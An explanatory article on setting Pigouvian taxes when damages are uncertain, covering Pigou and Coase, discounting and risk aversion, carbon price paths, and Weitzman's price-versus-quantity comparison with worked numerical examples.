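# Setting Pigouvian prices when damages are uncertain and possibly unbounded, from carbon to AI training compute

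## What is a Pigouvian price, and what must be known to set one?

A Pigouvian price is a charge on an activity that harms outsiders. The charge per unit equals the marginal damage, which is the harm from one more unit, when the activity is at its socially best level. Economists call this kind of harm an externality, a cost or benefit to people who are not party to an activity that its price leaves out. Carbon taxes are the best-known modern example. Congestion charges and some duties on alcohol and fuel rest on the same reasoning, and some proposals would extend it to the computation that companies use to train AI models. The price is named after Arthur Cecil Pigou (1877–1959), professor of political economy at Cambridge from 1908 to 1943.

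The principle behind a Pigouvian price is easy to state, but the right number is hard to find. Someone could add up the laundry bills around a smoky factory, but damage from a warming climate runs over centuries, and for some feared harms nobody can confidently name a largest possible loss. These harder cases are easier to understand as departures from the simple one, in which someone knows the damage.

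### Pigou's two net products

In *The Economics of Welfare* (1920), Pigou compared two returns on the same investment. The private net product is what a little more investment yields to the investor, and the social net product is what it yields to everybody, after subtracting any harm to others. Businesses consider only the private return. When the two returns are equal, self-interest tends to steer money and labour to where they do most for the country, but when they differ, too much goes into some activities and too little into others.

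Pigou's examples include both benefits and harms to other people. A lighthouse guides ships from which the owner cannot conveniently collect a toll, a lamp at a private door also lights the street, and scientific research, which he thought the most important case, leads to discoveries whose rewards pass quickly to the public. Among the harms, a landowner's game preserve sends rabbits over the neighbour's fields, and a factory in a residential quarter spoils the sites around it. The drink trade requires extra policemen and prisons, and a loan to a foreign government may pay for a war.

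Pigou distinguished these cases from that of the tenant farmer who will not improve land he must soon give back. A landlord and a tenant can solve that problem with a better lease, but no contract between a factory and its customers will help the people downwind, because they are not parties to it. The state can close the gap with what Pigou called "extraordinary encouragements" and "extraordinary restraints", most obviously subsidies and taxes. He pointed to the special taxes on alcohol in nearly all countries, and to the British petrol duty, which paid for the roads that motor cars wore out. The contents pages of *The Economics of Welfare* (1920) already list "a judicious employment of taxes and bounties" among the remedies, with direct coercion as an occasional alternative.

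### The size of the tax

Later textbooks turned this into a rule. Let q be the quantity of the activity, B(q) the total benefit to the people who carry it on and buy from it, and D(q) the total damage to everyone else. Society does best at the quantity Q where B(q) − D(q) is largest, and there the benefit of one more unit just equals its damage:

B′(Q) = D′(Q)

Without a charge, a firm continues until one more unit brings it no benefit, so B′(q) = 0. If it pays a charge t on each unit, it stops earlier, where B′(q) = t. The government sets t = D′(Q) to make the firm stop at Q.

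Suppose a factory makes q tonnes of goods a week. The q-th tonne earns it a profit of 120 − q dollars, and the smoke from that tonne costs the neighbours q/2 dollars in washing, repainting and illness. With no tax, the factory makes 120 tonnes, where the last tonne earns nothing and does $60 of harm. The best quantity is 80 tonnes, where the profit from the last tonne equals the harm it does (120 − q = q/2). The Pigouvian tax is the marginal damage at that quantity, $40 per tonne.

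| | Tonnes a week | Factory's profit before tax | Damage to neighbours | Profit minus damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No tax | 120 | $7,200 | $3,600 | $3,600 |
| Tax of $40 | 80 | $6,400 | $1,600 | $4,800 |
| Tax of $60 | 60 | $5,400 | $900 | $4,500 |

The $40 tax makes society $1,200 a week better off. A regulator could easily set the tax too high, at $60, because the last tonne produced at today's output does $60 of harm. That tax would stop production that was worth having and lose $300 of the possible gain.

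The net gain of $1,200 is unevenly distributed. The neighbours gain $2,000 and the treasury gains $3,200, while the factory loses $4,000. The factory pays twice the damage that remains because every tonne is taxed at the rate appropriate to the last one. The government doesn't have to give the revenue to the neighbours, since the tax corrects the quantity whoever receives the money.

### What the regulator has to know

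The regulator needs the marginal damage near the best quantity, in money. Pigou saw that some harms do not translate readily into money, and he deliberately passed over the distinction in his examples. Finding the best quantity also takes some knowledge of the factory's profits, unless marginal damage is flat. If every tonne did $40 of harm however many the factory made, the tax would be $40 and the regulator could leave the profit figures to the owner. (A government may also pick a quantity first and set whatever price it expects to bring that quantity about, which takes no estimate of damage at all.)

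Trial and error can replace some of this knowledge. Suppose the regulator starts with the mistaken $60 tax, then repeatedly resets it to the marginal damage it observes. Output first falls to 60 tonnes, where marginal damage is only $30. A $30 tax brings output back up to 90 tonnes and marginal damage to $45. The next round gives $37.50, and the tax closes in on $40. It converges because marginal damage in this example changes half as fast as marginal profit. If marginal damage changed faster than marginal profit, the swings would grow. The method does not work for harm that is irreversible or appears only decades later.

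The textbook result also assumes that the harm varies with the thing the government taxes. Pigou considered a special tax that some writers had proposed on income from foreign investments, and thought it unsatisfactory because only some of those investments did the harm. A tax on the factory's output has a similar defect because, unlike a tax on the smoke, it gives the owner no reason to fit a filter. Payers must also respond to the price, and a state-owned factory that can send its tax bill to the treasury will keep polluting.

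Markets must also be competitive. Suppose buyers would pay 120 − q dollars more for the q-th tonne than it costs to make. Competing firms would sell 120 tonnes in total. A monopolist, who has to lower the price on every tonne to sell one more, stops at 60, which is below the best quantity of 80. The $40 tax then reduces output to 40 tonnes, and the net gain to society falls from $4,500 to $3,600, the same as under competition with no tax.

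The last assumption is that nothing else distorts people's choices. Carbon taxes take a larger share of income from poorer households than from richer ones. If a government could compensate people with payments unconnected to their behaviour, it would have no reason to change the carbon tax rate to help the poor. But real governments redistribute through income taxes, which distort choices by discouraging work, so a lower carbon tax might be a cheaper way to help.

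Craig, Lloyd and Moore (2025), in *Do Distributional Concerns Justify Lower Environmental Taxes?*, show that the answer depends on why poorer households spend more of their budgets on fuel. If they would spend as richer households do once they had the same income, cutting the carbon tax redistributes no better than the income tax, and the best carbon tax stays at marginal damage. If they differ in tastes, or in circumstances such as where they live, the carbon tax can do some of the redistributing. To separate the two explanations, the researchers compared the spending of 46,918 US households with the answers of 1,448 people asked how they would spend a higher income. The patterns matched closely, so income explained most of the difference. At an assumed damage of $200 per ton of carbon dioxide, the Pigouvian tax was about 40 cents per dollar spent on gasoline, natural gas, electricity and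 heating fuels. The best uniform tax was 0.2 cents lower. If the rate could vary between households, those with incomes near $250,000 would pay 43 cents, and those with incomes near $100,000 would pay about 1.5 cents less than the Pigouvian rate.

The result depends on people's answers to a hypothetical question about what they would buy if they were richer. Craig and colleagues could check their survey against spending diaries only for what people buy now, and their model leaves out effects on wages and prices across the economy. Still, halving the assumed damage to $100 a ton would take roughly 20 cents off the tax, a hundred times as much as the correction for inequality.

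### Coase's objection

Coase (1960) argued in *The Problem of Social Cost* that the Pigouvian approach starts from the wrong question, because harm of this kind is reciprocal. A factory's smoke harms the neighbours, but a rule that stops the smoke harms the factory and its customers. He thought the aim should be to avoid the more serious harm, and that a tax equal to the damage would often give the wrong result.

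In his leading example, a cattle-raiser's animals stray onto a farmer's land and destroy $3 of a crop that is worth $12 and costs $10 to grow. A $3 charge on the cattle-raiser overstates the loss, since the farmer would leave the land uncultivated for any payment above $2, and society would then lose only the crop's $2 net gain. With the charge set that high, there will be too few cattle. A defender of Pigou can accept this by counting as damage only what remains once the victims have done whatever is cheaper than putting up with the harm. But the regulator then has to know the victims' options as well as the polluter's.

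Coase also argued that the parties may need no regulator. Suppose a third steer would destroy another $3 of crops. If the law makes the cattle-raiser liable, keeping the steer costs him $3 in damages. If it does not, the farmer will offer him up to $3 to do without the steer, and he gives up that money by keeping it. Since the steer costs him $3 either way, the herd ends up the same size, and the law determines who pays whom.

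The argument assumes that bargaining costs nothing, which Coase called "very unrealistic". People have to find each other, negotiate, draw up a contract and check that the other side keeps to it. *Understanding the Problem of Social Cost*, a later commentary, says economists were drawn to the article's first four sections, which take up seven and a half of its forty-four pages. They took less interest in the rest, where Coase compared ways of handling harm when transactions are costly. There he wrote that government regulation might well improve matters in cases such as smoke that affects "a vast number of people". He added that regulation has its own costs, and that doing nothing will often be the best choice.

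Bargaining becomes harder as more people are involved. In the factory example, cutting output from 120 to 80 tonnes costs the owner $800 a week in profit and saves the neighbours $2,000, so any weekly payment between those amounts would leave both sides better off. A single neighbour and the owner would probably agree quickly. With 2,000 households, each would gain only a dollar a week before paying anything, each would get the cleaner air whether or not it contributed, and somebody would have to collect the money. If the smoke harms people who are not yet born, they cannot bargain at all. Living people might bargain on their behalf, but nothing obliges them to do it well. Private bargaining is therefore mostly not an alternative to a tax when harms are widespread or far in the future, though Coase's warning about the costs of government still applies.

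### Pigou's own doubts

Pigou shared some of that worry. In a later chapter of *The Economics of Welfare*, he wrote that a gap between private and social net product makes only a prima facie case for intervention, because public authorities are liable to ignorance, pressure from organised interests and corruption. He was fairly hopeful at that point, because government had become more honest over the previous century and he thought expert commissions with long terms of office could avoid many of the failings of elected councils.

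By 1954, in *Some Aspects of the Welfare State*, Pigou had become more pessimistic. He returned to the example of a factory whose smoke raises people's washing bills, and still held that with "strict social accounting" the price of the factory's goods ought to include those bills. But he admitted that "we seldom know enough to decide" where and how far the state could usefully intervene. He added that pressure groups' propaganda might keep politicians from adopting even a perfect plan from economists.

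Scholars dispute how far Pigou himself supported Pigouvian taxes. Aslanbeigui and Oakes, in *On Pigou’s Theory of Economic Policy Analysis*, call it a mistake to suppose that he advocated taxes on externalities at all. On their reading, he supplied tools for judging policies case by case and believed that no general system was possible. His writings are certainly cautious, but the stronger claim is a little hard to square with the passage in which he introduced Marshall's proposal that builders in crowded districts should pay towards playgrounds, and remarked that the principle "is susceptible of general application". He seems to have believed in the principle but doubted that governments would know enough, or be disinterested enough, to apply it.

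### Harm that is uncertain, late or cumulative

Economists have standard ways to set a price when damages are only partly known. The simplest is to use the expected value, which is the average of the possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities. Suppose one more tonne has a 90% chance of doing $20 of harm and a 10% chance of doing $220. The expected marginal damage is 0.9 × $20 + 0.1 × $220 = $40, although neither possible outcome is $40.

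A certain loss of $100 and a one-in-ten chance of losing $1,000 have the same expected value, but most people would rather have the certain loss. Economists call this preference risk aversion and explain it by the idea that an extra dollar is worth more to a person who has little. Relative risk aversion, written η, measures how fast that value rises as people become poorer. In the usual formula, an extra dollar is worth 1/c^η to somebody whose consumption is c, so with η = 2, halving a person's consumption makes an extra dollar worth four times as much to them. Given a coin toss between living on $20,000 and living on $80,000, an average of $50,000, a person with η = 1 would accept as little as a certain $40,000 instead, and a person with η = 2 would accept as little as $32,000.

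Future damages must also be converted to their present value, the amount today that counts as equivalent. This is called discounting. At a yearly rate r, a sum X due in n years has a present value of X/(1 + r)^n. People discount because money invested now will grow, because later generations will probably be richer, and perhaps because people are impatient. The rate matters a great deal over long periods. Damage of $1,000 a century from now has a present value of about $52 at 3 percent and about $370 at 1 percent.

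A flow harm, such as noise, stops when the activity stops. A stock harm comes from something that builds up, as carbon dioxide does in the atmosphere, so a tonne released today does damage for as long as it stays there. The marginal damage of that tonne is the present value of all the losses it causes. If a tonne of a permanent pollutant does $2 of harm every year forever, starting next year, its marginal damage is $50 at a discount rate of 4 percent and $100 at 2 percent. The social cost of carbon is this present value for one more tonne of carbon dioxide. With a stock harm, the damage from today's tonne can also depend on how much other people release later, so a regulator who wants to price it must forecast those emissions too.

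## What should the price be when the damage is uncertain but limited?

In the factory example, the regulator knew how much harm each tonne of output did to the neighbours. Suppose instead that the regulator knows the harm per unit rises in proportion to the quantity, but not how fast. The q-th unit of an activity is worth 60 − q dollars to the people doing it and does kq dollars of harm to everyone else, where k is equally likely to be 1 or 9. The regulator must announce a price before anyone knows k.

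A risk-neutral society counts a dollar of loss the same in a good state of the world as in a bad one, so it should choose the quantity with the largest average net gain. Write E for the expected value. The best quantity makes B(q) − E[D(q)] as large as possible, and since the slope of an average is the average of the slopes, it satisfies

B′(q) = E[D′(q)]

The right price is therefore the expected marginal damage. Here k averages 5, so the condition is 60 − q = 5q, which gives a quantity of 10 and a price of $50.

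| | k = 1 | k = 9 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best quantity if k were known | 30 | 6 | |
| Best price if k were known | $30 | $54 | $42 |
| Net gain if k were known | $900 | $180 | $540 |
| Net gain at a price of $50 | $500 | $100 | $300 |
| Loss from not knowing | $400 | $80 | $240 |

The loss is larger when the harm turns out to be mild, because the $50 price has then prevented 20 units that were worth having. On average, not knowing k costs $240, so a study that determined k before the announcement would be worth up to that much.

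Averaging the two prices that would be right if k were known gives the wrong price, because $30 and $54 are marginal damages at two different quantities, while a single price leads to the same quantity whatever k is. At the average of $42, people would carry on 18 units, and the average net gain would fall from $300 to $108. Charging $54, as if the worst were certain, would reduce the average net gain by only $48, while charging $30, as if the best were certain, would turn the $300 gain into a loss of $900. Pricing too high does less damage than pricing too low in this example because harm rises so steeply in the bad case, but other numbers could reverse that.

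### Averaging the damage, not its causes

In that example, damage was proportional to the unknown k, so the regulator could use the average k. This doesn't work when damage is a nonlinear function of the unknown. Suppose warming will be either 2 or 4 degrees, with equal chances, and damage equals the square of the warming. The damage is then 4 or 16, an average of 10. Averaging the warming first gives 3 degrees and a damage of only 9.

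The error grows with the curvature of the damage function. *The climate beta* (Dietz, Gollier and Kessler, 2017) uses a damage function that includes a seventh power of temperature, to allow for catastrophe in a very hot world. For a seventh power alone, the average of the damages at 2 and 4 degrees is nearly four times the damage at 3 degrees.

The price depends on the damage from one more tonne, and the average of that damage is also higher than the damage at average warming. Let warming equal s times total emissions, where s is equally likely to be 2 or 4, and let total emissions be 1. If damage is the square of warming, extra emissions add damage at a rate of 2s² per unit, which is 8 or 32. The average of these is 20, but using the average s of 3 gives only 18. The average is higher because an extra tonne adds most to the temperature when extra heat also does most harm.

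Uncertain discount rates have a similar effect. The earlier $1,000 of damage a century away was worth about $370 today at 1 percent and $52 at 3 percent. If the two rates are equally likely to be right, the average is $211, but discounting at the average rate of 2 percent gives only $138. A single rate of about 1.6 percent would reproduce the $211, and that rate falls as the horizon lengthens because the low-rate case accounts for more of the average. In *The Weitzman Premium on the Social Cost of Carbon* (2025), a constant rate of 7.28 percent, plus 0.85 percent for population growth, gives $9.8 per tonne of carbon. Letting the rate decline over time as averaging requires raises the figure to $145.

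### Harm that comes when people are poor

Risk neutrality is a fair approximation when the harm is small relative to people's incomes and uncorrelated with them. If an extra tonne of emissions does the most harm in futures where people are already badly off, the approximation is poor, because a dollar is worth more to them in those futures.

Suppose people consume 100 today, and one more tonne will do harm D later, when they consume c. Let u′(c) be the value of an extra dollar to somebody who consumes c. A gain of p dollars today is worth u′(100) × p, and the later harm costs u′(c) × D, which varies from state to state. The price at which the two balance on average is

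p = E[u′(c)/u′(100) × D] = E[(100/c)^η × D]

where η is relative risk aversion and the second step uses the usual formula, u′(c) = 1/c^η. Say that there is a 99% chance that consumption stays at 100 and the tonne does $1 of harm, and a 1% chance that consumption drops to 50 and the tonne does $10 of harm. Ignoring impatience, the price is 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 10 × 2^η.

| η | Weight on a dollar in the bad state | Expected damage at the safe interest rate | Risk premium | Price |
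|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | $1.09 | $0.00 | $1.09 |
| 1 | 2 | $1.10 | $0.09 | $1.19 |
| 3 | 8 | $1.17 | $0.62 | $1.79 |

Daniel, Litterman and Wagner (2019), in *Declining CO2 price paths*, split a carbon price into the two parts in the table. If m is the weight on a dollar in each state, then E[mD] = E[m] × E[D] + cov(m, D). The product is the expected damage, converted into today's money at the rate on a riskless investment. The covariance, which measures how far the weight and the harm rise together, is the risk premium. At η = 3 the one-in-a-hundred bad state accounts for 45% of the price. (The weight has no ceiling as consumption approaches zero, which is how some arguments about catastrophe arrive at an infinite expected damage.)

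The premium can also be negative. If the $10 harm came in a future where consumption had doubled to 200, the price at η = 3 would be about $1.00, less than the expected damage of $1.09.

With economic growth, a higher η can lower the price. Suppose consumption grows 1.5 percent a year for a century, making it about 4.4 times higher in both states. The price is still $1.09 at η = 0, but it falls to $0.27 at η = 1 and $0.02 at η = 3. So the society that most dislikes risk would pay least to avoid the disaster. *Carbon Dioxide as a Risky Asset* (Bauer, Proistosescu and Wagner, 2023) describes this as a paradox of the standard formula. It arises because η measures both how much people dislike risk and how reluctant they are to give up consumption now to benefit richer people later.

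Many climate economists therefore use Epstein–Zin preferences, named after Larry Epstein and Stanley Zin, which give each attitude its own number. Welfare now, U, depends on consumption now, c, and on uncertain welfare next period, V:

U = [(1 − b)c^ρ + b(E[V^α])^(ρ/α)]^(1/ρ)

Here b is the weight on the future, 1 − α is relative risk aversion, and ρ sets how willing people are to move consumption from one date to another. When α = ρ, the formula reduces to the usual one. According to *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026), Crost and Traeger showed that letting α and ρ differ changes the best carbon tax only when there is risk, but that the change can then be large.

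The evidence for separate numbers comes mostly from financial markets, where shares have returned far more than safe bonds. Cai and Lontzek, in *The Social Cost of Carbon with Economic and Climate Risks* (2015), use this gap as evidence of what society would pay to make its consumption less risky, even though climate risk has no direct link to share returns. This evidence is indirect, and Daniel and colleagues acknowledge that Epstein himself later co-wrote a "potent critique" of using these preferences to describe individuals.

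### Is climate damage worst in poor futures or in rich ones?

A very hot future might be a poor one, because the heat did the impoverishing. It might also be a rich one, because a fast-growing economy burned more fuel and has more to lose. Economists sum up the relationship in a number called the climate beta, which is the percentage change in the benefit of having emitted one tonne less when total consumption is 1 percent higher. With a negative beta, cutting emissions works like insurance and pays most when people are poorest. With a positive beta it pays most when they need it least, and the analyst discounts the expected benefits at a higher rate:

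discount rate = safe rate + beta × risk premium

Dietz and colleagues put the safe rate in the United States over the last 150 years at about 1.6 percent and the risk premium at about 4.8 percentage points. A beta of 1 therefore means a rate of 6.4 percent.

Sandsmark and Vennemo argued in 2007 that the climate beta is negative, while Nordhaus concluded from his simulations in 2011 that the hottest futures are richer on average. Dietz and colleagues trace the disagreement to what each model treats as uncertain. Sandsmark and Vennemo vary only the severity of damage. Suppose climate damage takes 5% of income. If damage turns out 10% more severe, the benefit of cutting a tonne rises by 10% and consumption falls by about half a percent, which makes beta about −19. When only growth is uncertain, beta is positive and roughly equal to the exponent on temperature in the damage function, so it is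 about 2 if damage rises with the square of temperature.

To compare the two effects, Dietz and colleagues varied ten inputs at once in 50,000 runs of DICE, Nordhaus's model of the climate and the economy. Beta was close to 1 for horizons of up to about a century, because uncertainty about productivity growth far outweighed the other uncertainties. They centred productivity growth on 1.6 percent a year, with a standard deviation of 0.9 points. If growth stayed one standard deviation below the centre for a century, productivity would double, and if it stayed one above, productivity would grow nearly twelvefold. Damage of a few percent of income has little effect on whether a future is rich or poor compared with that range.

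Two of their assumptions push beta upwards. First, they assumed that damage is proportional to income on average, based on a single study of another climate model. If damage did not grow with income at all, the growth effect on beta would be smaller by 1. Second, they placed Weitzman's much more severe damage function three standard deviations above their central case, which gives it a probability of roughly one in 700. A higher probability of catastrophe would lower beta.

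A high beta raises the discount rate, but it need not lower the carbon price, because harm that grows with the economy is also larger on average. Dietz and colleagues assume consumption growth of 2 percent a year with a volatility of 4 percent. Raising beta from 0 to 1 then makes the expected harm grow by about 2.1 percent a year. It adds only 0.32 percentage points to the discount rate with a risk aversion of 2, and 1.6 points with a risk aversion of 10, so the price goes up. But with the 4.8-point risk premium they report from actual markets, the discount rate rises by more than the harm grows, and the price goes down. With a positive beta, the price is always below the expected damage discounted at the safe rate, even when it is higher than it would be with a beta of zero.

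### Waiting for better information

A regulator who expects to learn more can change the price later, but the prospect of learning matters today if people's actions in the meantime are irreversible. Arrow and Fisher (1974) and, independently, Henry (1974) showed that an irreversible step has an extra cost in this case, because it removes the chance to decide again with better information. Economists call the value of that chance an option value.

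Suppose draining a marsh would bring its owner $100. The harm to others will be either $20 or $160, with equal probability, and everyone will know which in a year. The expected harm is $90, so draining now would bring an expected net gain of $10. Waiting a year would reduce the owner's profit to $95, but the owner could then drain the marsh if the harm is $20 and leave it alone if the harm is $160. That gives a one-in-two chance of a $75 net gain, so the expected net gain from waiting is $37.50. The information accounts for $32.50 of this, because waiting a year without learning the harm would bring an expected net gain of only $5.

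A flat charge of $90 wrongly leads the owner to drain at once. If the government announces that next year's charge will equal the harm as it is known by then, the owner stands to gain by waiting and will wait on his own. If he has to decide this year, perhaps because his lease is ending, the charge has to be $127.50, to cover both the expected harm and the lost option. So whether a regulator should add an option value to the price depends on whether the person paying it can wait.

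The argument also works in the opposite direction. A company that builds equipment to capture its carbon cannot get the money back if warming turns out mild, so abatement has an option value of waiting too. For a stock harm such as carbon dioxide, the permanence of the emissions only matters if bad news would make people want to take some back out of the air. The permanence of the investment matters if good news would make them wish they had not built the equipment. Theory alone cannot say which effect is larger. Carbon dioxide outlasts any power station, which favours early action, but cheap carbon removal would weaken that case. (Acemoglu and Lensman apply similar reasoning to AI in *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2023), where irreversible harm makes even a risk-neutral planner adopt a new technology gradually.)

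### Can the price start high and fall?

In the example at the start of this section, the regulator charges $50 while k is unknown and either $30 or $54 once it is known, so the average price falls to $42 even though nobody is averse to risk. Daniel, Litterman and Wagner also found that the carbon price falls over time in a much fuller model, whereas in most earlier climate models it starts low and rises.

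They treat carbon dioxide in the air as an asset with a negative return, and use a branching tree like those traders use to price options. People choose how much to abate in 2015, 2030, 2060, 2100, 2200 and 2300. Between dates, people learn, with equal odds, that the climate is more or less fragile than they thought, and the last uncertainty is resolved in 2300. They have Epstein–Zin preferences with a risk aversion of 7. The cost of abatement falls by at least 1.5 percent a year, and faster if people have already abated a lot.

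The price in Daniel and colleagues' base case starts above $100 a tonne, rises briefly and then declines over the following centuries. Salon (2019) reported that it might start above $200. In *Why Oil Giants Figured Out Carbon Costs First*, Wagner wrote that he and his co-authors "were unable to get the price below $100". They describe early abatement as insurance against bad news that may come too late to act on. They say the price declines because there is less to insure against as the news arrives, and because technical progress makes abatement cheaper.

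They also calculated the cost of delaying abatement. Five years without abatement would be as bad as losing 11% of consumption in each of those years, or about $24 trillion in all. For ten years the figures are 23% and about $100 trillion, and for fifteen years 36% and about $230 trillion. In the model, a first period without abatement makes the next period's price lower than it would otherwise have been, although Salon explained the high price partly as a way to make up for lost time.

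These numbers depend heavily on the researchers' assumptions about catastrophe. In their base case, a world 3 degrees warmer has a 25% chance of passing an irreversible tipping point within 30 years, and a world 6 degrees warmer is certain to. They call the 6-degree global threshold unduly conservative at best and arbitrary at worst. They also say that no single price is correct, but they defend the claim that the price should fall over time.

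Olijslagers, van der Ploeg and van Wijnbergen (2020), in *Commit to a Credible Path of Rising CO2 Prices*, rejected that claim. They used the same risk aversion of 7 in a model without long gaps between decisions. In their model, climate damage is proportional to the size of the economy, so the harm from a tonne of CO2, and with it the price, rises as the economy grows. When they made uncertainty shrink over time, as in the 2019 model, the price rose more slowly but still rose. It fell only when they allowed enough carbon removal to reverse all the warming since 1900, and then only after 2200. They also objected to using a temporarily high carbon price to speed up learning in clean energy, because a subsidy does that directly.

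Bauer and colleagues, who include Wagner, rebuilt the 2019 model with newer climate science and a risk aversion of 10. At a discount rate of 2 percent, the price is about $250 a tonne in 2020 and falls over time, as in the 2019 model. They ran the model a thousand times with different discount rates, levels of risk aversion and rates of technical progress, and the typical price fell under every emissions scenario. But they attribute the fall in their main results entirely to cheaper abatement. This leaves the 2019 paper's more striking explanation, that the price falls as uncertainty is resolved, rather weak, since both its critics and Bauer and colleagues conclude that learning is not the main cause.

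Some of the remaining disagreement may come from how the models define the price. If nearly all emissions have stopped, the price needed to keep them down is only the abatement cost of the last tonne, which can fall even as the harm from emitting another tonne rises. Olijslagers and colleagues similarly note that the 2019 decline sets in long after the economy has given up fossil fuels.

The dispute matters more for investors than for this year's charge, because a company choosing a steelworks has to guess the carbon price decades ahead. Olijslagers and colleagues want governments to commit to a rising path, since uncertain prices give companies a reason to put off investment. But a government that committed to fixed numbers couldn't use what it later learned about damage. In the example with k, the information was worth $240 only because the regulator could still change the price. A government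 could instead commit to a rule for revising the price as evidence about damage comes in, which would keep that value but leave companies uncertain about future prices.

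## When is it safer to fix the quantity than the price?

It makes no difference whether the government fixes the price or the quantity if, as in the examples so far, the regulator knows what the harmful activity is worth to the people doing it and is unsure only about the damage. In the example where k was 1 or 9, a price of $50 led people to choose exactly 10 units, and a law limiting them to 10 units would have had the same effect. Adar and Griffin (1976), in *Uncertainty and the Choice of Pollution Control Instruments*, found that taxes, pollution standards and auctioned pollution rights all bring society the same expected gain when only the damage is uncertain.

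The choice between a tax and a cap matters when the government doesn't know the abatement cost, which is what firms lose by cutting back. A tax then fixes the cost per unit but leaves the quantity uncertain, and a cap does the reverse. Governments often enforce a cap with tradable permits, each allowing one unit of the activity. The permit price rises or falls until firms want exactly the number issued.

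### One price or one quantity

The standard analysis is Weitzman's *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974). In it, a regulator must set either a single price or a single quantity before learning the abatement cost, and can't change it for a while. Firms know their costs when they decide how much to abate.

Suppose a factory emits q tonnes of a pollutant. Giving up the q-th tonne would cost it 160 − 2q dollars on average, but the true figure is equally likely to be $10 higher or $10 lower. The slope of the marginal abatement cost, c, is 2, and the standard deviation of the cost shock, σ, is 10. The q-th tonne does 100 + q dollars of harm, so the slope of marginal damage, b, is 1. Expected marginal abatement cost and marginal damage are both $120 at 20 tonnes, so the regulator can choose a cap of 20 tonnes or a tax of $120 per tonne.

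Under the cap, the factory emits 20 tonnes whatever its costs. If its costs are high, one more tonne would be worth $130 to the factory and do $120 of harm, so the cap is too strict. If its costs are low, the cap is too loose. Under the tax, the factory emits 25 tonnes when its costs are high and 15 when they are low. The ideal amounts are 23.3 and 16.7 tonnes, so the tax makes emissions respond too much to costs.

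If the government replaces the cap with the tax, the factory emits five more tonnes when costs are high, saving $625 in abatement costs, and five fewer when costs are low, spending an extra $575. The average saving is $25. The five extra tonnes do $612.50 of harm, while the five fewer avoid $587.50, so harm rises by an average of $12.50. Since the saving exceeds the added harm, the tax is better by an average of $12.50.

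Now suppose the q-th tonne does 6q dollars of harm, which is still $120 at 20 tonnes but rises much faster. The factory behaves as before and saves the same $25 on average. But the five extra tonnes now do $675 of harm and the five fewer avoid only $525, so average harm rises by $75. After subtracting the $25 saving, the cap is better by $50 on average.

In general, a tax makes emissions vary by the cost shock divided by c. That saves σ²/(2c) of abatement cost on average and adds bσ²/(2c²) of damage, so

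advantage of a price over a quantity = σ²(c − b)/(2c²)

| | b = 1 | b = 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Best emissions if costs are high or low | 23.3 or 16.7 | 21.25 or 18.75 |
| Emissions under a cap of 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Emissions under a tax of $120 | 25 or 15 | 25 or 15 |
| Average loss under the cap, compared with the best emissions | $16.67 | $6.25 |
| Average loss under the tax, compared with the best emissions | $4.17 | $56.25 |
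| Advantage of the tax | $12.50 | −$50.00 |

A price is better when marginal abatement cost is steeper than marginal damage, and a quantity is better when marginal abatement cost is flatter. The size of the uncertainty affects how much better one instrument is than the other, but not which one is better. The formula is exact when both curves are straight lines, as they are here. Weitzman offered it as an approximation for other curves when the uncertainty about costs is small.

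Weitzman also noticed that fixing the price instead of the quantity can lose much more than it can gain. With b at 1 and σ at 10, the price does better by at most $12.50, whatever the value of c, but it does worse by $100 when c is 0.5. When the marginal cost of abatement is nearly flat, a small mistake in the tax produces a very large change in emissions. When it is very steep, emissions hardly change and the two instruments give almost the same result. He thought this was a reason for a cautious planner who is unsure of the slopes to prefer quantities.

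He gave the example of an emergency rescue that needs a certain number of aircraft. Ordering airlines to supply them would be inefficient, because some could do it more cheaply than others, but offering a price per flight might bring too few planes. He also noted that large companies hardly ever use prices to allocate resources between their own divisions. Ford and General Motors had tried it in a limited way and gone back to planning.

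Having many firms strengthens the case for a price, as long as their costs do not all move together. Suppose four factories share the emissions in the b = 6 example, each with an independent $10 shock. A tax is then better than a fixed quota for each factory by $6.25, because each factory adjusts to its own costs and their errors partly cancel in the total. But if the factories can trade permits, those with low costs sell to those with high costs, total emissions stay fixed, and the cap is again better than the tax, by $12.50.

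### When cost and damage move together

Uncertainty about damage doesn't appear in the formula. Suppose marginal damage could be $30 higher or lower than the regulator expects, for reasons unrelated to the factory's costs. Under the tax, the factory emits its five extra tonnes as often when damage is unexpectedly low as when it is unexpectedly high, so on average the error doesn't change the comparison between the tax and a fixed quantity.

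This no longer holds if damage tends to be high when abatement is expensive. Stavins (1996), in *Correlated Uncertainty and Policy Instrument Choice*, challenged the habit of treating uncertainty about damage as irrelevant. Karp and Traeger (2018), in *Taxes Versus Quantities Reassessed*, retell his example of a sunny day in a polluted city. Ultraviolet light produces more ozone, which makes ozone more expensive to control, and people spend more time outdoors breathing it. A tax would let polluters emit more on those days, when emissions do more damage.

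If marginal damage rises by φ dollars whenever marginal abatement cost rises by one dollar, the advantage of a price becomes

σ²(c − b − 2φc)/(2c²)

The tax has the advantage only when b/c < 1 − 2φ. With b at 1, c at 2 and φ at one half, its $12.50 advantage becomes a $12.50 disadvantage. If φ is above one half, a cap can be better even when marginal damage is constant. Stranlund (2015) likewise found in *A Note on Correlated Uncertainty and Hybrid Environmental Policies* that constant marginal damage is neither necessary nor sufficient for a simple tax to be the best policy. If φ is negative, so that damage is low when abatement is expensive, the case for a tax is stronger than it would be based on the slopes alone.

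How often this matters is an empirical question. Kaplow and Shavell (2002), in *On the Superiority of Corrective Taxes to Quantity Regulation*, think cost and damage are usually unrelated, because how a pollutant affects the body has little to do with how filters are engineered.

### Thresholds

The case for a cap is clearest when damage suddenly becomes severe beyond a known level of pollution. Weitzman's example is the amount that makes a river just unfit for swimming. The Kleinman Center for Energy Policy's *Robust Carbon Markets* (2020) likewise advises policymakers to limit the quantity if there is such a threshold, and to set a price if each ton does the same damage but abatement might become very expensive.

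Suppose that in the b = 1 example, where the tax was better, emissions above 22 tonnes would also kill the fish in a river, a loss of $1,000. The $120 tax would cause that loss half the time. The regulator could raise the tax to $126, which holds emissions to 22 tonnes when costs are high, but the factory would then emit only 12 tonnes when costs are low. This higher tax does about $1 worse on average than a cap of 20 tonnes.

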